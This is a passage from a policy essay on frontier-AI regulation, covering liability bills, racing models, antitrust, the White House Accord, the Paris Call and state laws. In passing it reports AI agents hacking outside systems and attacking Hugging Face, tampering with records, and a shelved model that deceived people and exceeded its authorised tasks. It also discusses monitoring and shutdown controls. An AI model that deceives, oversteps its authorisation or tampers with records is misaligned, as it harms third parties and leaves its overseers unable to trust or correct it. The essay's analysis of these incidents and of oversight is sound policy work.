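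A Rhode Island bill from the same year follows Weil's thinking about bystanders. A developer would be strictly liable when its model injured someone who wasn't using it, if a person who did the same thing would have been at fault. The injured person wouldn't have to prove what the developer should have done differently. California has already passed a narrower law, AB 316, which took effect in January 2026. Companies that build or use an AI system can no longer defend themselves in court by saying that it acted autonomously, the excuse that Andreas Matthias thought a maker of learning machines could reasonably give. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or that somebody else was to blame.

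Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, proposed in June 2025, would make AI developers immune from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their models, as long as the developers publish how the models work and what their limits are. This immunity makes some sense for mistakes that a doctor can catch, but much less for an agent that acts faster than anyone can check.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would remove a frontier developer's liability for an event that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or did at least $1 billion of damage, if the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the event intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Supporters can say that the public would get information in return. But in the worked example, the company's saving from the safeguard would fall from $0.25 billion a year to nothing,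 unless a court might call it reckless to go without one. A published report doesn't oblige a company to buy the safeguard, so lawmakers who remove liability for the largest disasters would need some other way to get it installed.

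## Can a company slow down on its own?

American law lets any AI company delay its own models, and David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to do so if they were frightened. Jacob Coxon said the companies kept going because people inside each one expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped.

### Two companies and a choice

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. Each pair of numbers below shows what an outcome is worth to A, then to B. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

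| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two companies face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Both would rather both slow down than both race. But A does better by racing whatever B does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if B slows down and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true of B, so both race and get 1 each.

The 4 is right only if getting ahead of a cautious rival is worth the extra risk of disaster. A founder who thinks a rushed superintelligence could well kill everyone should rate getting ahead at less than 3, perhaps at 2. A's best choice is then to do whatever B does, so each company will slow down if it is confident that the other is slowing down too. Founders who believe their own warnings should therefore be able to slow down together without anyone threatening them, provided each can check on the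 other.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives a fuller model, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions take time, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level, so if the winner chose 0.7, the chance is 30%.

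The model also includes enmity, *e*, which measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*. When *e* is 0, a team values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, and when *e* is 1, it considers that victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can win by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It will therefore cut its safety and win whenever *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* > Δ/*e*. So the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e* (or 1, if that is lower) and still win. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1), it chooses 0.3, and the chance of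 disaster is 70%. If enmity is only 0.5, it can choose 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%.

In this model, a company can slow down on its own only if it is ahead. It can use its lead to work on safety, and it can be even more careful if its rival would not much mind losing to it.

Extra teams make this harder because they shrink the leader's lead. If capabilities are random and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the leader's average lead is one-third with two teams and one-sixth with five. Under full enmity, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

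Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information about the teams' capabilities also makes the race more dangerous. In their model, if two teams know neither team's capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If they know both, the chance averages 67%. Two teams that discover they are almost equally capable will cut their safety to almost nothing.

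If Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, as Sacks claims, the model would have only two teams. Having fewer teams lowers the risk on average, but not if the two are close. Neither of two equal teams can slow down without falling behind, so in the model they are more dangerous than a crowded field with one team far ahead. Sacks also told the two companies to agree not to build superintelligence, whereas each team in the model chooses its safety level alone. If they could agree and keep to it, their lead over each other would stop mattering, and they could slow down by as much as their lead over whoever is third.

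The model assumes a single race for one prize, with nobody selling anything along the way. Real companies sell each AI system to customers, who don't want one that disobeys them, so some safety work helps a company compete. They can also see what a rival does one month and respond the next, which gives them a reason to cooperate that a single race does not.

### The lead over Chinese and open models

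Google is close enough to the front to make the duopoly Sacks describes doubtful, although Demis Hassabis did back the call for a slowdown. Meta has refused to join one. Chinese developers are the hardest competitors to include in any agreement, and several of them publish models that anyone can download.

Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026). Epoch AI put the gap in hacking at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026).

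If the American leaders stopped completely and Chinese developers kept their present pace, the leaders would lose their general advantage in about three months. That is much less than the one or two extra years Amodei wants for alignment research. If the leaders instead slowed to three-quarters of their Chinese competitors' pace, a three-month lead would last a year.

These are rough figures. Raschka compared public models, and frontier companies have stronger unreleased ones, so the real lead may be longer. Developers who are behind also learn from those ahead, partly by training on leading models' answers, so a slowdown in San Francisco might slow them down too.

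Amodei wants to protect the lead by restricting exports while the United States negotiates with China. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei has asked Congress for three bills, on chipmaking equipment, chip exports and chip security. After a state visit by President Xi Jinping, the White House decided to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a small start to negotiation that Amodei welcomed. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported around the same time that Trump did not want to go further. The United States could use the hotline to warn Beijing that a swarm of agents has escaped, but the hotline gives neither country a reason to build the next model more slowly.

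### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law allows a company to slow down on its own, but the model and the table both suggest that companies would slow down more if they could do it together. Whether the law allows them to coordinate depends on what they agree to.

Rivals can lobby together for a law that would slow them all. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't forbid companies from jointly seeking legislation, even if they hope it will hurt a competitor. Rivals can also warn each other about cyberattacks. The two federal antitrust agencies said in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems if the sharing was properly designed.

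Shared safety standards are usually lawful too, if the process is fair and each company still decides for itself what to release and when. A court would weigh the benefits of such a standard against any harm to competition. Companies could agree on how to test a model for hacking ability, but the legal risk is greater if they also agree that nobody will release a model that scores above a certain level.

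An agreement to delay models or limit training would be the most useful kind for pacing AI development, but also the riskiest in court, because it would restrict what competitors produce. An awkward precedent is the 1969 case in which the US government accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, which ended in a settlement. Unlike the carmakers, who were delaying something that would have protected the public, AI companies would say that their delay protects it.

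A judge might refuse to consider that defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves. They argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, which is very close to the argument for pacing. The Supreme Court ruled against them and said that a defendant can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

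Amodei wants permission for frontier companies to discuss pace and agree on limits, with the government mediating if it is willing. The Justice Department can write a letter saying that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but that would not be enough, because customers can still bring antitrust suits, as some did in September, and claim three times their losses. Congress could protect the companies from such suits by passing an exemption.

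The president can also let companies coordinate under existing law. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and approved for national defence. Officials used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical goods. The attorney general would have to find that an arrangement less harmful to competition could not achieve the same purpose.

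Another solution is a law that sets the pace, because each company would then be obeying the government rather than agreeing with its rivals. Sacks opposes both a waiver and new rules. Without either, each company can do only what it is willing to do alone, so the companies' record since September is a fair test of his advice.

### What the companies have held back

OpenAI made the clearest sacrifice when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its alignment test results. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

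OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision seems to have delayed it by weeks. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product. Holding back the release didn't necessarily slow development, because OpenAI's engineers kept working and a company can use a shelved model internally to help build the next one. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that stricter requirements are now slowing its releases. Outsiders can't check this by counting releases, because only OpenAI knows how many there would have been without those requirements.

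Sam Altman also delayed OpenAI's stock-market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu quotes him. The delay avoided some pressure from public shareholders and did not leave OpenAI short of money. The company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. On 29 September, it launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent.

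In November, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a new model in AI research, and that its next model would be delayed until January. Amodei presented these and other voluntary actions as first steps towards the law he wants, and wrote that the company hopes "to formalize" them over time. Until it does, Anthropic can drop them at any time. The 14-day wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he would require by law, though it makes sense for a company to do less alone than it would if its rivals had to do the same.

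In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause on its own if its AI systems' abilities outran its safety measures. It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, partly because competitors were pressing ahead, Time reported. One would expect a company in the model to do the same once its lead had shrunk.

The current policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which Anthropic meets if it observes or expects a large enough speed-up. On 5 November, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, and said it had not observed a large enough speed-up from current models.

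The statement deserves some weight because Anthropic made it while trying to sell shares, in a document that investors can sue over if it is misleading. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that METR's work made a difference. Still, Anthropic wrote the threshold, decides when it has reached it, and can change the consequences. A threshold slows a company down only if crossing it makes the company do something it would rather not do.

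It is also hard to tell why a company held back. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even though it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a decision in ways that outsiders can't easily see. A delay until January might be a sacrifice for safety, or the model might not be ready.

### What the evaluators may see and publish

Embedded evaluators could answer some of these questions, depending on the terms each company gives them. Anthropic described its terms in October, and OpenAI set out its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

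| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Like an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Right to publish | Anthropic can't veto reports | The assessors publish independently |
| The company's powers | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

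Of the three newcomers, Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models deceive people, while Transluce and Goodfire study how models work internally. OpenAI has brought in more organisations, but Anthropic's six seem to have freer access. Anthropic's other outside evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish. An evaluator limited to an agreed scope can miss a problem outside it, just as OpenAI's own leaders missed the significance of its agents' message board.

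A company's power to redact evidence matters most when the evidence is about the speed of AI development. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on this because it could help rivals go faster, but a rival would need to see such evidence before slowing down. The power to ask for a delay in publication creates a similar problem, because a warning about a model is much less useful after the model is released.

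METR's staff now work with both companies, so they could confirm that each was keeping its promises without telling either what the other had built. In the model, information is dangerous because teams learn how close they are but can't see or control how careful the others will be. A report that a rival did wait 14 days would give a company the reassurance it needs without showing who is ahead. METR would have to publish such findings, because an evaluator who privately passed one company's plans to the other could become part of an unlawful agreement between them.

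By early December the companies' main steps stood as follows.

| Promise | What the company has done | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will hold back models that fall short of its standards | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, then released GPT-6.2 Astra | Release dates, but not how OpenAI uses models internally |
| OpenAI will accept embedded evaluators | Signed agreements with four organisations | Who they are, and whatever they publish |
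| Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators | Let in six METR staff, who have published criticism of it | METR's reports, apart from the redactions |
| Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model in AI research | Says it has begun | Nothing, unless an evaluator confirms the dates |
| Anthropic will delay its next model until January | The date has not arrived | The release date, but not the reason for it |

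The steps that would slow AI progress most directly are also the hardest to check. Outsiders can see when a company brings in evaluators or releases a model, but only people inside the company can see how fast its research is moving.

### The White House Accord

Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The six were Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk (for xAI), Google chief executive Sundar Pichai and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. According to Mascellino, the document is two pages long, and one of them holds the signatures.

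The signed text, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports almost in full, begins from Sacks's principle that every company is responsible for making its own technology safe. It then asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Staff monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training as well as after release, and make sure that models don't hack into other systems.
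2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

This list is sensible, as July's attack on Hugging Face shows. OpenAI had left off its software for monitoring models' reasoning, a lapse that would disable the first layer. The second layer depends on whether anyone listens to the internal team. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

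But the accord doesn't limit how fast a company develops AI, so a company could put all four layers in place without slowing down. The layers don't require companies to publish the auditor's findings, which go to the company's own board, or to give the auditor the access that METR has at Anthropic. Amodei is therefore generous when he writes that the accord "advocated similar steps across the industry".

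The accord creates no new legal requirements, and its four layers include no penalty for ignoring them. Trump called it morally binding. Its signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later, but the accord contains no stronger threat. At the outset, Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They can do that lawfully, but agreeing at those meetings to delay their models would carry the same antitrust risk as agreeing anywhere else. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that informal approval from officials doesn't protect competitors from the Sherman Act, and Trump's signature on a voluntary accord probably wouldn't either.

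Within a week, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Officials that senior could put pressure on a company that broke its word, but they would first have to learn of it, and the accord only provides for reporting within the company.

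### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, most of them by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, ten companies and four civil-society groups as the first signatories. Others could still sign, and a day later the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) included Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI.

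| | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | United States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
| Companies that signed both | Anthropic, OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Companies that signed only one | Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI | Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Synthesia |
| Limit on pace | None | None |
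| Penalty for a breach | None | None |

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that Bessent took part in the meeting, but neither the United States nor China signed. A slowdown that covered only the companies that signed would leave out Google, Meta and every Chinese developer.

The Paris Call asks more of developers than the accord does. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use, which covers the kind of model that attacked Hugging Face. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers, and everyone promises to share warnings about serious incidents. If companies could trust those warnings, they would know more about their rivals' failures than they do now.

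Much of the declaration's wording is loose. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". A company that already allows independent evaluation doesn't have to change anything, and one that doesn't allow it can say evaluation wasn't appropriate. On sharing warnings, the signatories agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French AI safety group CeSIA told Stanciuc's outlet that it lacked teeth.

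Its firmest sentence commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. What this requires depends on the country. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can fine those that don't. In a country without such standards, the promise doesn't commit a company to anything definite.

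A voluntary promise can have legal consequences in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission has treated broken privacy promises as deceptive since the 1990s, even where no law required the company to make them. It could treat a broken safety promise the same way, if the promise was definite and mattered to customers. It would struggle to prove that a company's internal controls were not "robust", the word in the White House accord. It could much more easily show that a company waited only three days after promising to wait 14, as long as someone inside had recorded the dates.

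## What does doubt about the danger imply for regulation?

Two common arguments against new regulation depend on premises that their supporters rarely state. The first is that the country needs no new rules if the danger is exaggerated, and the second is that it needs none if founders take responsibility.

### From an exaggerated danger to no rules

A danger can be exaggerated and still be large. If Evan Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is ten times too high, the chance is still 1%, and regulators in other industries act on far smaller risks. In the United States, the maker of an airliner must show that any failure that would destroy the aircraft is "extremely improbable", which the Federal Aviation Administration interprets as a chance of about one in a billion per hour of flight.

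Anyone who argues that AI needs no regulation because its danger is exaggerated has to show that the remaining danger is too small to justify even a cheap rule. They also have to show that AI does no other harm worth regulating, or that existing law already deals with it. Trump hasn't argued for any of this in detail. David Sacks has argued that lawsuits and customers will keep companies careful, but these pressures work worst for the largest disasters.

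People who answer Trump by defending Hubinger's 10% accept his assumption that the case for regulation depends on it. Recent state laws don't rely on that figure. An Illinois bill defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The NotPetya malware did about ten times that much damage in 2017 without AI. California's legislators also gave reasons for their law that a sceptic could accept. *California SB 53* (Emerging Technology Observatory, 2025) reproduces their findings, including that greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust".

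### From responsible founders to no rules

The White House accord starts from the principle that each company must make its own technology safe. This principle makes regulation unnecessary only if every company that could cause a catastrophe follows it. Suppose there are five such companies, and each independently has a 95% chance of being careful enough. The chance that all five are careful enough is about 77%, and with ten companies it falls to about 60%.

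Relying on responsible founders also requires that they stay responsible and stay in charge. OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within five days. The public had no say in the outcome, whichever side was more careful. As its rivals pressed ahead, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, even though the same people were still running the company.

Founders need knowledge as well as good intentions. OpenAI's leaders didn't grasp the significance of their agents' message board, and an outside inspector might have asked about it. Even if a founder is careful and well informed, people outside the company need a way to confirm it. A responsible founder has little reason to object to a rule that provides one, unless the rule is expensive or badly designed.

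### When a rule is worth its cost

Whether a rule is worth having depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, how much of the risk the rule removes and what it costs. Call the yearly probability of the harm *p*, the loss *L*, the share of the risk that the rule removes *r*, and the rule's yearly cost *C*. The rule prevents an expected loss of *p* × *r* × *L* each year, so it is worth its cost when that is more than *C*. Rearranged, the condition is:

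*p* > *C* / (*L* × *r*)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. The table gives it for four rules, assuming a loss of $500 billion. All the figures are invented.

| Rule | Yearly cost | Share of risk removed | Break-even yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive testing | $10 billion | 10% | 20% |
| Cheaper testing | $1 billion | 10% | 2% |
| Incident reporting | $50 million | 1% | 1% |
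| A limit on the speed of development | $100 billion | 50% | 40% |

Someone who puts the yearly chance of such a disaster at 5% should support the cheaper testing and the incident reporting, and oppose the other two. So two people who agree about the danger can still disagree about a rule because they expect it to cost different amounts.

These probabilities are yearly. A 20% chance of disaster each year means an 89% chance of at least one in ten years, and very few people believe the risk is that high. A 2% chance each year means an 18% chance over a decade. Hubinger's 10% covers a whole decade, so it needs to be converted to a yearly probability before it goes into the formula.

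The Forecasting Research Institute's survey on epidemics allows a less artificial calculation. Its experts estimated that safeguards would cut the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people from 1.5% to about 0.4%. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million, which makes 100,000 deaths a loss of $1.3 trillion. Removing 1.1 percentage points of that risk is therefore worth about $14 billion a year. The probabilities are guesses, and applying an American value to lives everywhere is debatable, but people can find the result persuasive without believing in superintelligence. One of the main safeguards, screening orders for synthetic DNA, would regulate companies that make DNA rather than AI.

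### Objections to the calculation

The obvious objection is that nobody knows *p*. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of extinction estimates also applies to many smaller catastrophes, such as a $500 billion cyberattack, which has never happened. If the yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster could be anywhere from 0.1% to 99.7%, like the extinction risk in Andrew Lohn's example, the formula would not show whether any rule in the table was worthwhile. At the bottom of that range, a rule that removed 10% of the risk would be worthwhile only if it cost no more than $50 million a year.

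Ignorance does make information valuable, however. Suppose the yearly chance is equally likely to be 1% or 40%. The average is 20.5%, so the expensive testing rule barely pays, with an expected gain of $0.25 billion a year. If officials could learn the right figure before deciding, half the time they would find it was 1% and reject the rule. The other half, they would adopt it and gain $10 billion a year. Their expected gain would rise to $5 billion a year, so the information would be worth $4.75 billion a year. Real incident reports would provide much less certainty, but they could still be worth collecting at a small fraction of that price, even if they never directly prevented an accident.

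A second difficulty is that *C* includes more than the cost of lawyers and auditors. If a rule delays a medicine that AI would have helped to find, the deaths of people waiting for it are part of the cost. This is the main reason the speed limit in the table does so badly. If the disaster would cost about $12 trillion, as COVID-19 did, rather than $500 billion, the speed limit's break-even probability would fall from 40% to about 1.7%. People who want to slow AI down mostly have to believe that a disaster would cost much more than $500 billion or that a slowdown would cost little.

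Share prices are a poor guide to this cost. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) links a $2.5 trillion sell-off of technology shares in November to Democratic victories in the midterm elections. Investors may have feared regulation, among other things. But a company's shares also fall when customers or competitors stand to gain at its expense, which isn't a loss to society as a whole.

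Sceptics and supporters argue less about *r*, the share of risk removed, although it may be the most important term. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development would increase the danger, partly because fewer people would have the tools to defend themselves. If they are right, *r* is negative, and the restrictions aren't worth having no matter how likely a catastrophe is. People who are terrified of AI therefore have as much reason as Trump to want to know whether a rule works.

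The formula also leaves out power. A government that can block a model's release can use that power for other purposes. Platformer reports that critics fear the Trump administration would use licensing to keep out models whose output it considered "woke", or to press companies for favours. Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology makes these fears hard to dismiss. A costly approval process could also increase private power by reducing competition for the few companies that can afford it. Lawmakers can limit both dangers with narrow grounds for refusal, appeals to a court and exemptions for small developers, but each safeguard also gives a reckless company more ways to resist regulation.

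Finally, rules are hard to undo. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easy to change while its effects are hard to foresee, and hard to change once they are clear. A government may therefore act too late if it waits, or lock in a rule against the wrong danger if it acts early.

Recent American experience suggests that some AI rules are quite easy to undo. Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on safety testing on the first day of his second term. New York's legislature passed its frontier AI law in 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that amendments cut these to $1 million and $3 million before the law took effect. An agency with staff and a budget would be harder to abolish, which is a good reason to write expiry dates into the more intrusive rules,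 though it is a weak reason to reject a duty to report accidents.

### How much belief each measure needs

The common measures can be put in rough order of how large a danger someone would have to believe in before supporting them.

| Measure | What a supporter has to believe | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and whistleblower protection | AI sometimes goes wrong in ways companies would rather not discuss | Accept |
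| Social resilience, such as better defences for hospitals and power grids | Some people will misuse AI, whatever its developers do | Accept, and put it first |
| Testing and outside audits | A company may misjudge its own model, with serious results | Accept as a way to gather evidence |
| Licensing, or a power to block models | One bad release could do harm that nobody can repair later | Reject |
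| Limits on the speed of development | The danger is very large and is growing faster than people can learn to control it | Reject |

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk of extinction turned out to be negligible. Incident reports meet this standard because they also reveal ordinary faults. So does preparing a hospital to keep running through a cyberattack, whether the attacker is a group of AI agents or an amateur hacker. In 2024, Kapoor, Narayanan and other researchers proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or ban outsiders who test their models in good faith. Kapoor and Narayanan now also want early warning of AI self-improvement, which would be hard to provide without some testing.

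They object to licensing because it tries to keep powerful AI in few hands. They think that would be hard to enforce and would leave society brittle, because it would rely on a few companies never making a serious mistake.

Other sceptics favour different amounts of regulation. Gary Marcus, who thinks AI won't kill all humans, asked senators in May 2023 to require safety reviews before companies deployed AI widely, similar to the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of drugs. He supported stronger regulation than Narayanan and Kapoor have because he was concerned about misinformation and concentrated power. Sacks briefly accepted audit standards before rejecting new regulation.

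Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun would rather governments regulate the uses of AI than the research. Under this approach, a government could set standards for a chatbot that gives medical advice, but not for the model underneath it. This makes sense for most harms, since the same model can write poems or diagnose rashes. But the approach doesn't address the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing, before anyone had applied the main model to anything.

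As his fears have grown, Amodei has moved down the table, asking first for transparency, then testing, then a slower pace. In June, before he asked for a slower pace, he wrote that tougher measures might become necessary if AI came to look less like aircraft and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials". The ban on superintelligence that Bernie Sanders wants would go at the bottom of the table.

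### The rules in force or pending

Lawmakers have mostly chosen measures near the top of the table. The leading American state laws on frontier AI require disclosure, and one also requires audits, but the European Union goes further.

| Law | When it applies | Time to report a serious incident | Yearly outside audit | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | No | No |
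| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours | No | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | No, but officials can evaluate a model themselves | Yes |

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the nation's first frontier AI safety law. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, developers must publish a yearly account of how they judge and reduce risks, and a report on each model before releasing it. The law also protects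 employees who report dangers.

Under SB 53, a company that breaks its published promises can be fined up to $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic check on whether companies keep those promises, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

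SB 53 has a more surprising gap, because it counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that the rule on loss of control did not require it to report the attack. The law has a separate category for models that deceive their developers, which might cover the agents' tampering with records, but that reading is also open to dispute. If the law doesn't cover this attack, the best-known near miss so far, it fails to collect the information that makes a reporting law useful.

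New York's law is close to California's, but it also gives rulemaking power to a new office. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, places this office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Such an office can correct a bad definition faster than a legislature can.

Illinois's law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, is the first in the United States to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). It also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). The audits address much of the complaint about California's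 law, but they begin in 2028, after the period in which Amodei fears a botnet.

The EU AI Act imposes basic duties, such as technical documentation, on developers of most general-purpose models. It adds stricter duties for models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic kept up its recent revenue for a year, 3% would be about $2 billion, which is much harder to ignore than California's $1 million. But the Act generally exempts research and testing before a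 model goes on the market, so it might not have applied to the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### Who gets to write American rules

The Trump administration has spent more than a year trying to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In a December executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money. Platformer reports that in spring 2026 his officials pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop safety and transparency bills. Even so, states were regulating AI more by June, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

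The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since that December and holds that no president or agency can erase them (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)). The group is right that a president can't do so by executive order alone. An agency sometimes can, but only with power that Congress has given it. The serious dispute is therefore about what Congress should do.

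In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft Great American AI Act that would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. They argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks of AI don't stop at state lines. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but found opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

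After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors narrowed the override, according to Capitol Releases, and introduced the frontier AI parts as the FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan's summary of the bill, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), sets out duties that grow with a company's size:

- Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
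- A developer with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and $10 billion of such spending must also hire a licensed outside organisation to assess its risks continuously, with access to unredacted records.

The bill, at least in this summary, defines loss of control without requiring a death or injury, so it would fit the Hugging Face attack better than SB 53 does. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. This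 largely answers the fear of a political licensing system, because a president who disliked a company couldn't quietly delay its application.

The outside assessors would have a harder job, because they would have to judge whether a developer had reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is close to the break-even calculation, and it needs probabilities that Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can supply. In practice, an assessor would probably check instead whether the company had taken recognised precautions.

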